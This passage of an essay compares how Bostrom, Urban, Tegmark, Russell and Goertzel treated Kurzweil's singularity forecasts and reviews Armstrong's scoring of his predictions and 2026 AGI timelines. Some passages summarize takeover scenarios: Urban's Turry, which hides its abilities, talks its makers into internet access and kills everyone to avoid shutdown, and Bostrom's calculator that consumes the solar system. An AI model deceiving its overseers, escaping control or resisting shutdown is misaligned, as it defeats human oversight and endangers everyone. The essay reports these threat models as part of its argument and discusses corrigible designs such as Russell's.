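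His next objection applies to nanobots too. The human retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and people are limited by how fast they can make sense of the information. An implant that delivered more of it would not help much unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved, and those parts make up almost the whole brain. Anyone who could build a replacement for them would already have built a human-level AI, and would not need to implant it.

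Sending information out of the brain runs into similar problems. An implant that picked up a healthy person's silent speech would only do what a microphone already does. Sending thoughts directly from one brain to another would be harder, because each brain stores ideas in its own way. The device would have to translate between them, and Bostrom thinks this would probably require human-level AI.

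Bostrom sees some promise in brain implants. In one experiment on rats, an implant learned to recognize the brain activity for two memories, "left lever" and "right lever". By sending an especially clear version of the correct pattern, it improved the rats' performance beyond its normal level. A human brain might also learn to use an implant, as an infant learns to use its eyes. But Bostrom asks why the same information couldn't be shown on a screen instead.

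Kurzweil could accept much of this, since he expects the machine part of a merged mind to do most of the thinking. That part would then be an AI, and people would have to know how to build it before they could merge with it. They would also have to decide what goals to give it before any merged person existed whose values it could share.

In this section Bostrom asks only whether implants could lead to superintelligence. In chapter 9 he considers a safety approach he calls "augmentation", which starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent. Kurzweil's hopes for merger depend on something very similar, but Bostrom does not mention him there. Augmentation can work only if the original motives are good enough and survive the change, and Hibbard and Barrat had challenged Kurzweil on these points.

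### What Kurzweil took from Bostrom

Kurzweil used Bostrom's work more in 2005 than Bostrom later used Kurzweil's. Two of the epigraphs in *The Singularity Is Near* come from Bostrom's early papers.

The first is from "How Long Before Superintelligence?" (1997), which Bostrom wrote as a graduate student. In the lines Kurzweil quotes, Bostrom argues that people will almost certainly choose to build superintelligence once they can. He reasons that every step toward it brings profits, better medicines and relief from dull or dangerous work, that armies want it too, and that there is no natural place to stop. Elsewhere in the paper, he estimates the computing power of the brain, extends the trend in hardware and argues that superhuman AI will arrive in the first third of the twenty-first century. His method and date at the time were both close to Kurzweil's.

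The second epigraph is the hopeful passage on disease and poverty from "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), which also contains the warning about paperclips. Bostrom explains in the paper that a well-meaning team could make a mistake in designing a machine's goals, or a machine's makers could design it to serve only themselves. He also describes a less obvious failure, in which the machine creates a world that looks desirable but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

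Kurzweil left these warnings out of the epigraph, but Bostrom was not a pessimist, and the epigraph gives a fair idea of why he wanted superintelligence soon. Bostrom thought that people would probably build it sooner or later, and that it could then protect them from other dangers, such as nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive it and then superintelligence as well. He therefore concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people developed superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

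Kurzweil expected molecular manufacturing to arrive a few years before strong AI, the order Bostrom considered more dangerous.

Kurzweil also took his definition of existential risk from a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", not just to humanity, which suits Kurzweil, because machines that replaced people and flourished would also be intelligent life from Earth. But in the same paper Bostrom describes a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the whole solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Bostrom had already published the kind of AI scenario that Hibbard found missing from Kurzweil's book.

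### Confident Corner and Anxious Avenue

In January 2015 the blogger Tim Urban published a two-part essay on AI on his site, Wait But Why. In the first part he relied on Kurzweil's account of the pace of change, including the law of accelerating returns and the claim that the twenty-first century will bring a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth. In the second he asked when superintelligence would arrive and whether it would be good for people.

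Urban plotted experts' answers to the two questions on a chart and found that more than three quarters of them fell into two groups. People on "Confident Corner" are sure that things will go well, while people on "Anxious Avenue" think that extremely good and extremely bad outcomes are both plausible and do not know which to expect.

The chart improves on the simple contrast between optimist and pessimist because it separates confidence about dates from confidence about outcome. When Urban discusses dates, he lists Kurzweil alongside Joy, who accepted Kurzweil's forecasts but drew the opposite conclusion from them.

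Urban makes Kurzweil his "tour guide" to the bright side. He gives Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 correctly and describes his inventions, his nanobots and his hope of defeating death. He admits that he badly wants Kurzweil to be right, but he also quotes critics, including the author Douglas Hofstadter, who compared Kurzweil's ideas to good food blended with dog excrement. Urban guesses that for every expert who fervently agrees with Kurzweil, three think he is far off.

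Urban was surprised that most of these critics did not call Kurzweil's future impossible. They thought it could happen if people reached superintelligence safely, which they considered the hard part. Urban illustrates this in his Wait But Why essay by quoting the passage from Bostrom's 2003 paper that Kurzweil had used as an epigraph. He uses it more fairly than Kurzweil did, because he tells readers that Bostrom is one of the most prominent people warning about AI.

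Urban barely mentions that Kurzweil wrote about danger. He says that Kurzweil's book is over 700 pages long and that "around 20" of them deal with potential dangers, but the chapter on danger alone has 36 pages. His figure of 20 may be about right if he counted only descriptions of dangers and left out the pages on relinquishment and defense. His page total for the book must include the notes and index.

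Urban then quotes Kurzweil's "because it will be us" and calls this a "brush-off of the dangers of AI". That is a harsh but defensible comment on how little Kurzweil wrote about AI. But the quotation comes from page 420, where Kurzweil also concludes that there will be no absolute protection from strong AI. Urban leaves out this conclusion, which makes Kurzweil sound much more complacent than he was.

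Urban also uses some of Kurzweil's most alarming material without naming him. In a box on gray goo he works through the calculation in Kurzweil's chapter on danger, with the same figures, and then the stealthy version, in which terrorists spread their nanobots around the world before they strike. Urban's source notes, which he warns readers are boring, cite Kurzweil's book, but he does not mention Kurzweil in the box. Readers therefore meet these calculations as "nanotechnology lore" and learn only later that Kurzweil wrote little about danger. (Drexler e-mailed Urban after the post appeared to say that the gray goo story "belongs with the zombies".)

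Urban immediately responds to the idea of merging by asking why Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk are so worried if Kurzweil is right. Their worry is a reason to look further, but Urban's argument against Kurzweil comes in a story about Turry, a machine that a small company builds to write advertising notes by hand. Turry's goal is to write as many notes as possible and keep improving. She becomes superintelligent without her makers noticing, persuades them to connect her to the internet for an hour, and a month later kills everyone because people might switch her off.

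Nobody in Urban's story has time to merge with Turry. The story assumes that a machine can go from below human intelligence to far above it in weeks or less, which Kurzweil denies. Urban says that Bostrom considers a fast rise most likely, but he does not tell readers that Kurzweil's answer depends on a slow one.

Urban comes closest to the real disagreement in an aside about alien civilizations, where he points out that both camps expect AI from Earth to spread through the universe, but that in Kurzweil's version "we'll be that AI". He also describes Kurzweil and Bostrom disagreeing in person at Google, where Kurzweil interrupted Bostrom's talk from the audience and Bostrom, clearly annoyed, reminded him that questions came at the end.

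### Tegmark's digital utopians

In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark also sorts people into three main camps by when they expect human-level AI and whether they expect it to be good. "Techno-skeptics" think human-level AI is too far off to worry about. "Digital utopians" think it may come this century and will almost certainly be good. Members of the "beneficial-AI movement", including Tegmark, agree that it may come this century but think a good outcome depends on work people do beforehand.

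Tegmark's leading example of a digital utopian is Larry Page, a cofounder of Google. Tegmark recalls a long argument at a party in which Page told Musk that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free rather than trying to stop or enslave them. Tegmark traces this position to Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* and says that Kurzweil continued and refined it. Another digital utopian he names is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by rewarding it for good results.

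Kurzweil fits part of the description, because he also sees machine intelligence as the next stage of evolution and expects it to fill the universe. But "almost certainly good" is much stronger than the "better than even" odds he gave in 1999.

Putting Kurzweil and Page in the same camp also hides a difference between them. In Tegmark's account, Page was willing to welcome digital minds as successors, and he accused Musk of being "speciesist" for favoring human beings over them. Kurzweil thinks people will not have to choose between humans and digital minds, because they will become the new minds themselves. Someone could find Page's view repugnant and still accept Kurzweil's, or could think Kurzweil is only describing the same replacement in more pleasant terms.

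Tegmark had cofounded the institute that organized the Asilomar conference, so he knew that Kurzweil took an interest in safety. By 2024 Kurzweil was calling for aligned AI, and he could have belonged to Tegmark's own camp as easily as to the utopians.

Tegmark returns to Kurzweil in chapter 4 and summarizes Kurzweil's forecast that people will replace their organs and then upgrade their brains. Tegmark does not call this impossible, but like Bostrom, he doubts that copying or extending the brain will be the first route to human-level AI. Engineers did not build a convincing mechanical bird until about a century after the first airplane, and Tegmark expects that they will likewise find a simpler design for intelligence before they can reproduce the evolved one.

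### Russell's answer to merging

Russell, a coauthor of the standard textbook on AI, cites Kurzweil in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a chapter on the poor quality of the debate about AI risk. Part of the chapter responds to proposals for simple fixes, such as switching the machine off, putting it in a box or merging with it. Russell quotes Kurzweil's prediction that people will become the AIs and that their thinking will be mostly nonbiological by the late 2030s or 2040s. He notes that Kurzweil welcomes this, whereas Musk sees merging mainly as a defense against being left behind.

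Russell describes two obstacles to brain implants. Engineers would have to connect a device to brain tissue and supply it with power, and nobody understands higher thought well enough to know where the connections should go. He thinks people may overcome both, because sensors are becoming very small and the brain might learn to use an implant without anyone knowing exactly how. He is more hopeful about this than Bostrom was. But he writes that if people need brain surgery to survive their own technology, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line".

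This is a good answer to Musk, who proposed merger as a way to survive. It is weaker against Kurzweil, who would want to merge even if AI posed no threat, because he thinks people would gain so much from it. An answer to Kurzweil would have to explain why merging is undesirable or why it won't keep anyone safe, and Russell attempts neither in this passage.

Russell proposes building machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would let a person switch it off, because the attempt would be evidence that it was about to do something the person did not want. Like Hibbard's, Russell's machine would have no incentive to get around its makers' safeguards, which answers Kurzweil's 2005 claim that no purely technical strategy could work. But its good behavior depends on whether engineers can build that uncertainty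 in and keep it there.

### An optimist who agreed with Bostrom

Urban lists Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is trying to build human-level systems, among the thinkers on Confident Corner who share many of Kurzweil's predictions. But in *Superintelligence*, a long reply to Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) sides with Bostrom on how quickly a singularity would follow human-level AI, expecting a gap significantly shorter than Kurzweil's sixteen years. He therefore accepts one of the main premises of the case for alarm but is still hopeful.

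Goertzel's reasons for hope differ from Kurzweil's. He argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky often show that a terrible outcome is possible and then discuss it as if they had shown it was likely. He also thinks they treat the danger of one kind of machine, which maximizes a fixed reward, as a danger of AI in general. He prefers the idea of "open-ended intelligence", which he takes from the researchers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas. In their view, a mind organizes itself and keeps changing as it interacts with a complex world, so it need not pursue one goal, such as making paperclips, forever.

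The first criticism is partly right. Bostrom argues that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could have a foolish goal. We can't infer from that alone how often developers would build such a machine. Bostrom is cautious about this in his first chapter, where he says only that he thinks an extremely good or extremely bad outcome is somewhat more likely than a balanced one. He sounds much less cautious in his last pages, where he compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb.

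Goertzel's alternative is less reassuring than he suggests, because a mind that could outgrow the goal of making paperclips could also outgrow the goal of looking after people. He concludes that the future is wide open and uncertain, as it has always been, but this is not a prediction that it will go well.

### What the camps leave out

Urban's chart shows what people conclude but not why, and people in the same corner may have conflicting reasons. Kurzweil is hopeful partly because he expects machine intelligence to rise gradually, while Goertzel is hopeful even though he expects it to rise quickly. If machines did improve very fast, much of Kurzweil's argument would fail, but Goertzel's would be almost unaffected.

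Some writers have also changed their views. According to *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker's profile of Bostrom, he first encountered these ideas when he became a transhumanist, joining a "quasi-utopian movement" that expected accelerating technology to transform human life. Yudkowsky, whom Urban places on Anxious Avenue, calculated in a 1996 essay that the singularity would come in 2021 and added that he would like to bring it about sooner. Goertzel remembers him in those years as seeming more excited than frightened.

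The camps also fit probabilities poorly. The survey Urban used to introduce his chart asked experts how likely various effects of human-level AI were. On average, they gave 52 percent to a good or extremely good outcome, 31 percent to a bad or extremely bad one and 17 percent to a neutral one. An expert who gave those answers would be hopeful on balance and still have good reason to be afraid. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate of "better than even" could mean 52 percent or a much higher figure, and it covered every danger to a civilization, not only AI.

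The camps are still useful to a newcomer. A reader of Urban or Tegmark quickly learns that someone can accept Kurzweil's dates and fear the result, which many journalists had missed. Berke learned something similar from reading three books together. She treated Kurzweil and Barrat as the two sides and credited Bostrom with the vocabulary that let them address the same questions, though Kurzweil had been using some of that vocabulary since 2005. The camps become misleading when a camp's name replaces what a member wrote. Kurzweil, for example, is labeled a "digital utopian" even though he had calculated how long gray goo would take to consume the living world.

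### Four works, four questions

| | Quotes and dates accurate? | Says he wrote at length about danger? | Reports that superintelligence cannot be controlled? | Finds the real disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Yes | No | No | Partly: doubts that merger can come before AI, but does not discuss Kurzweil's hopes for it |
| Wait But Why | Yes, apart from the page count | Barely, and calls his answer on AI a brush-off | No | Yes, but mostly in an aside |
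| Tegmark | Yes, though "almost certainly good" overstates his view | Not where he assigns him to a camp | Not in the passages on him | Partly: blurs merging with being replaced |
| Russell | Yes | Not in the passage on merging | Not in the passage on merging | Partly: takes up merger, but answers Musk better than Kurzweil |

Leaving out what Kurzweil says about danger matters least in Bostrom's case, because Bostrom cites him for a word and a recommendation and never calls him an optimist. It matters more in Tegmark's case, because Tegmark puts Kurzweil in a group he defines by its lack of worry.

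Kurzweil's sentence about control would have been most useful to Russell, whose book is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Russell could have presented Kurzweil as someone who saw the problem, thought it had no technical solution and turned to merger partly for that reason. This would have given readers a clearer choice between designing correctable machines and having people become machines that nobody can correct.

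## Stuart Armstrong's tests of Kurzweil's predictions

Writers who borrowed or disputed Kurzweil's date for human-level AI could not yet test it, but they could test his earlier predictions. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, did so twice. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* suits such a test because Kurzweil gave 2009 and 2019 a chapter each and described them in plain statements that readers could later check.

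Armstrong thought that experts tend to judge badly when they do not learn quickly whether they were right, as is usual in forecasting AI. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), a LessWrong post, he wrote that Kurzweil had given people a track record, which was better than credentials.

### The predictions for 2009

Armstrong first picked ten predictions at random and judged them himself. He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. He wanted more than one judge, so he asked for volunteers on LessWrong and on Reddit's futurology forum. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine did.

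He split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and rated them as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. One volunteer rated all 172, while another rated only ten. The volunteers gave 531 ratings in total, about three for each statement.

Armstrong published his instructions to the volunteers in a companion post on his methods. He gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011. He told the volunteers to interpret words such as "routinely" as a reader in 1999 would have, and not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. They were to give full credit for predictions that now seemed trivial, since these might not have seemed trivial at the time.

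Forty-two percent of the ratings were true or weakly true, and 46 percent were false or weakly false. The result hardly changed when Armstrong gave each volunteer equal weight, so the volunteer who rated every prediction had not skewed it. A separate group rated the list on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works. Their ratings were harsher, with 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false.

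Armstrong's write-up includes no measure of agreement between individual volunteers, but a 12-point gap between two groups rating the same book is large. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, because Armstrong told only his own volunteers to judge each statement separately from those around it. A Youtopia volunteer might have marked a true statement false because the rest of its paragraph was false.

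### The predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. He again used random order and the five-point scale, as he explained in his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. Thirty-four people sent in ratings, and 24 rated every statement.

Armstrong asked the assessors to judge the predictions against the world as it was in 2019. The year mattered because Kurzweil had predicted that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely. This was false in 2019 but became true for a while in 2020 because the pandemic closed schools and offices, which had little to do with Kurzweil's theory.

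Kurzweil's twenty-year predictions were much less accurate than his ten-year ones. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers judged about a quarter of the predictions true (12 percent) or weakly true (12 percent), and about two-thirds false (52 percent) or weakly false (15 percent). They could not decide about 10 percent.

This time Armstrong measured how much the volunteers agreed. He numbered the scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false) and calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each statement. The deviation would be 0 if everyone chose the same number, about 1.4 if the ratings were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half chose 1 and half chose 5. The average deviation was 0.97, so a typical rating was about one step from the average for that statement. The volunteers disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread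 that it rarely mattered if a student had no computer (a deviation of 1.7).

The assessors agreed completely on five statements, all about simulated presence, and marked all five false. Kurzweil had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images that could fool someone into thinking the other person was in the room, and convincing artificial touch to be widely available. These failures have much the same cause, so counting them as five makes his record look worse than it was. Counting related successes separately can also make his record look better than it was. For example, a forecaster who predicts faster chips in laptops, phones and supercomputers will probably be right about all of them or none.

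The successes included a prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption to protect their privacy while databases recorded almost everything they did. One reader of Armstrong's 2013 post looked through the 2019 list and found that Kurzweil had expected too much change in hardware, such as carbon nanotube chips, but had done better on software. In the predictions most relevant to AI, he had foreseen wide use of neural networks, as well as speech recognition and machine translation good enough for ordinary conversation. Much of this had arrived only in the previous few years, and the reader doubted that anyone could have predicted it in 1999 by extrapolating from the performance of the methods then in use.

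### How Kurzweil scored himself

Kurzweil (2010) had already rated his own 147 predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as correct, he claimed a success rate of 86 percent, about twice what Armstrong's volunteers gave him.

Near misses explain little of the difference between Kurzweil's score for his own predictions and Armstrong's. Kurzweil rated 12 predictions "essentially correct", meaning that they were likely to come true within a year or two. Without them, he would still have rated 78 percent of his predictions correct. Armstrong had also allowed two extra years for predictions to come true.

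Kurzweil defends near misses by citing his 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, his computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor would then win the money, but Kurzweil argues that his view of the future would have been essentially right, because critics like Kapor think he is wrong by centuries. This defense is reasonable for a forecast made decades ahead, but less so for his 1999 book's predictions about 2009, where a delay of three years is almost a third of the period.

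Part of the difference comes from who drew up the list. Armstrong found 172 predictions where Kurzweil found 147. In another count, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces, Kurzweil found only 108 and rated 102 of them correct or essentially correct. One item on Kurzweil's list of 147 combines the claims that voice-controlled computers are everywhere, that they handle simple business precisely and that they often come with an animated character. Kurzweil marked the whole item "partially correct". Armstrong made the claim about the animated character a separate statement, so it could be judged wrong separately.

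Splitting a prediction into parts can also raise Kurzweil's score. He predicted intelligent roads for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, but was uneasy about giving credit for something so obvious. Another reader scored some of the predictions, counting each as correct only if every part was right, and gave Kurzweil 10 to 20 percent where Armstrong had given him about half.

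The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, applies this stricter rule to its own predictions. Lee (2026) explains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that a prediction with several conditions counts as right only if all of them hold. By that rule, two of the report's ten predictions from the previous year were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

Most of the difference probably comes from how Kurzweil interprets his own predictions. He predicted that phone calls would routinely include high-resolution moving images and marked this correct, although he noted that most American wireless carriers did not yet offer mobile video calls. He also predicted that people would create most text by dictation, and marked this "partially correct" while admitting that they did not. He gave himself credit in both cases because the technology existed, but a reader in 1999 would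 have taken him to mean that most people would be using it.

Armstrong's volunteers may have judged the predictions too harshly. Some readers of his post suggested that people on LessWrong might not know about the newest products, or might be less charitable to Kurzweil than he was to himself. But the volunteers had no stake in the result, and their random lists kept them from picking out only the worst failures, as Kurzweil accused other critics of doing. When the journalist Alex Knapp scored the same predictions for Forbes and found most of them wrong, The New Atlantis reprinted its favorite, a prediction of continued economic expansion, which failed when the world economy shrank in 2009.

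### Predictions that a fair judge could mark either way

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 "most portable computers do not have keyboards". He marked this correct because music players, cameras, phones and tablets had no alphabetic keyboard and far outnumbered laptops. Most readers in 1999 would have pictured a laptop, and laptops still had keyboards in 2009. But Kurzweil points out that his full prediction described devices that make phone calls, access the Web and give directions, which sounds much more like a smartphone.

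That reading helps him, but it excludes the cameras and most of the music players he counts. Among smartphones, the iPhone had a touch screen and many BlackBerrys had a small keyboard. "Weakly true" and "weakly false" are both fair verdicts for 2009, though the prediction was plainly true ten years later.

He also predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", including rings and earrings. His evidence includes music players clipped to shirts, health monitors woven into undergarments and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, although a phone in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket. Hearing aids do contain computers, and a research firm estimated that makers of wearable products used about 500 million processors in 2009. A judge who relies on that estimate could choose "weakly true", but "weakly false" seems fairer because someone who believed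 the prediction in 1999 would have expected to see computers in people's jewelry, and hardly anyone wore them there in 2009.

Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 people would commonly use translating telephones for many pairs of languages. In October 2009 a company released Jibbigo, an iPhone app that translated speech between Spanish and English, and it added Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic early the next year. Kurzweil marked the prediction "essentially correct". He was remarkably close about when engineers could build such a phone, but wrong about how commonly people would use one, because very few people talked to foreigners through a phone in 2009.

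Kurzweil's date for strong AI is a prediction about what machines will be able to do, not how many people will use them. His predictions of that kind have been more accurate than Armstrong's totals suggest.

### What the scores say about strong AI

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster who was very bad at assessing himself. He thought getting even 30 percent right was far better than chance, because many of the predictions were quite specific. His readers asked how he knew what chance would give. A statement put together at random would almost always be false, but nobody makes predictions that way. The best comparison would be with other informed people's 1999 predictions on the same subjects, but Armstrong had no list of these.

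Kurzweil was wrong about most of what he predicted twenty years ahead, and he graded his shorter-term forecasts generously, so he has probably claimed too much certainty about his longer-term ones too. Armstrong suggested checking the predictions for 2019 again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was ten years early, and in 2039, in case he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. The same corrections would also change Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029. A ten-year delay would move it to 2039. If change takes twice as long as he thought, the thirty years become sixty, and the date moves to 2059.

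But these corrections assume that strong AI will be late for the same reasons as computerized earrings. Whether people wear them depends on fashion, price and what else they can buy. Strong AI depends mainly on research and computing power, and few predictions on the lists test Kurzweil's judgment of those.

Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009, which was his estimate at the time of the capacity of a human brain. IBM's Sequoia reached that speed in 2012, three years late. The fastest machine of 2010 was only about three doublings short, although a critic had called the prediction laughably wrong. Kurzweil's trend for computing power held up much better than his forecasts of daily life.

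The scores provide almost no evidence about whether the singularity will turn out well. No prediction about 2009 or 2019 could test how a machine far more intelligent than people would treat them. The scores are indirectly relevant because a man who judges his own forecasts leniently may also judge his own hopes leniently. That is a reason to examine his arguments about the outcome more carefully, but it does not make a bad outcome more likely.

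Armstrong examined warnings about AI as well as optimistic predictions. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Kurzweil's 1999 book among its five case studies, along with Omohundro's paper on AI drives, which Barrat had used as his main answer to Kurzweil.

### The 2029 date at the end of 2026

Kurzweil still expects human-level AI around 2029, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (September 2026). Many experts thought the date too optimistic when he first gave it, but a good number of them now agree with him, and some expect human-level AI sooner.

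For example, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. By October 2026 he was saying two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. He also admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public pay attention, so his words may be a little stronger than his private estimate.

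The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind even faster. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote on November 13 that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible.

His main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, he recalls, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 it won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 it took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field. Patel accepts that AI has been better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new theories. But he argues that this matters less in AI research, where researchers mainly need to know whether a change makes training more efficient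 and can run an experiment to find out. He therefore expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and then to make so much progress in one year that the other fields soon follow.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had reached a similar conclusion three days earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather give up all its human researchers, even the best, than give up the AI. Before this update, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50 percent chance that such a system would arrive before 2029.

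They changed their forecast because of a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

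*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on November 27, is a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

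They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep making itself much better with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that such improvement would continue for long. Yudkowsky raised much the same question when he objected to Kurzweil's curves, and it is still open.

Forecasts made earlier in 2026 also put AGI later. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, gave a median of 2050 in a survey that ended in May, according to Lee. Its strict definition required AI to outperform top experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* reported that early in the year the forecasting site Metaculus gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40 percent chance of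 reaching AGI by 2030. All these figures predate METR's report and most of the year's results in mathematics.

Definitions matter as much here as they did for portable computers. The latest State of AI Report predicts "AGI 2027" without saying what would count, so its author will be as free to interpret the term when grading the prediction as Kurzweil was with "common". An AI could also replace a company's researchers in 2027 without having the full range of abilities that Kurzweil's strong AI requires.

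*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares popular forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. This work is messier than the tests, and AI could handle only much shorter jobs than its test results suggested. The length of job it could handle at OpenAI also grew more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Progress on tests may therefore make human-level AI seem nearer than it is.

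Even so, recent AI forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Professional forecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the heads of AI companies only a little faster. Anyone who moved Kurzweil's date to 2039 or 2059 because the gadgets he predicted arrived late would have been correcting for a mistake that AI forecasters were not making.

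For years, people often treated Kurzweil's 2029 date for human-level AI as a sign of overconfidence. The date is no longer obviously too early, since well-informed people now disagree about whether it is too early or too late, but it is still fair to say that he was too sure of it. Median forecasts run from 2027 to 2050, so nobody should be nearly certain of one year, and there was far less evidence in 1999. Human-level AI in 2029 would be an impressive success for Kurzweil, but it would not prove that his certainty was justified.

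Of Kurzweil's predicted dates, 2045 for the singularity now looks the most doubtful. Patel and the AI Futures Project expect machines to take over AI research within a few years and to improve very quickly after that. If they are right, Kurzweil was wrong to put the singularity about sixteen years after human-level AI.
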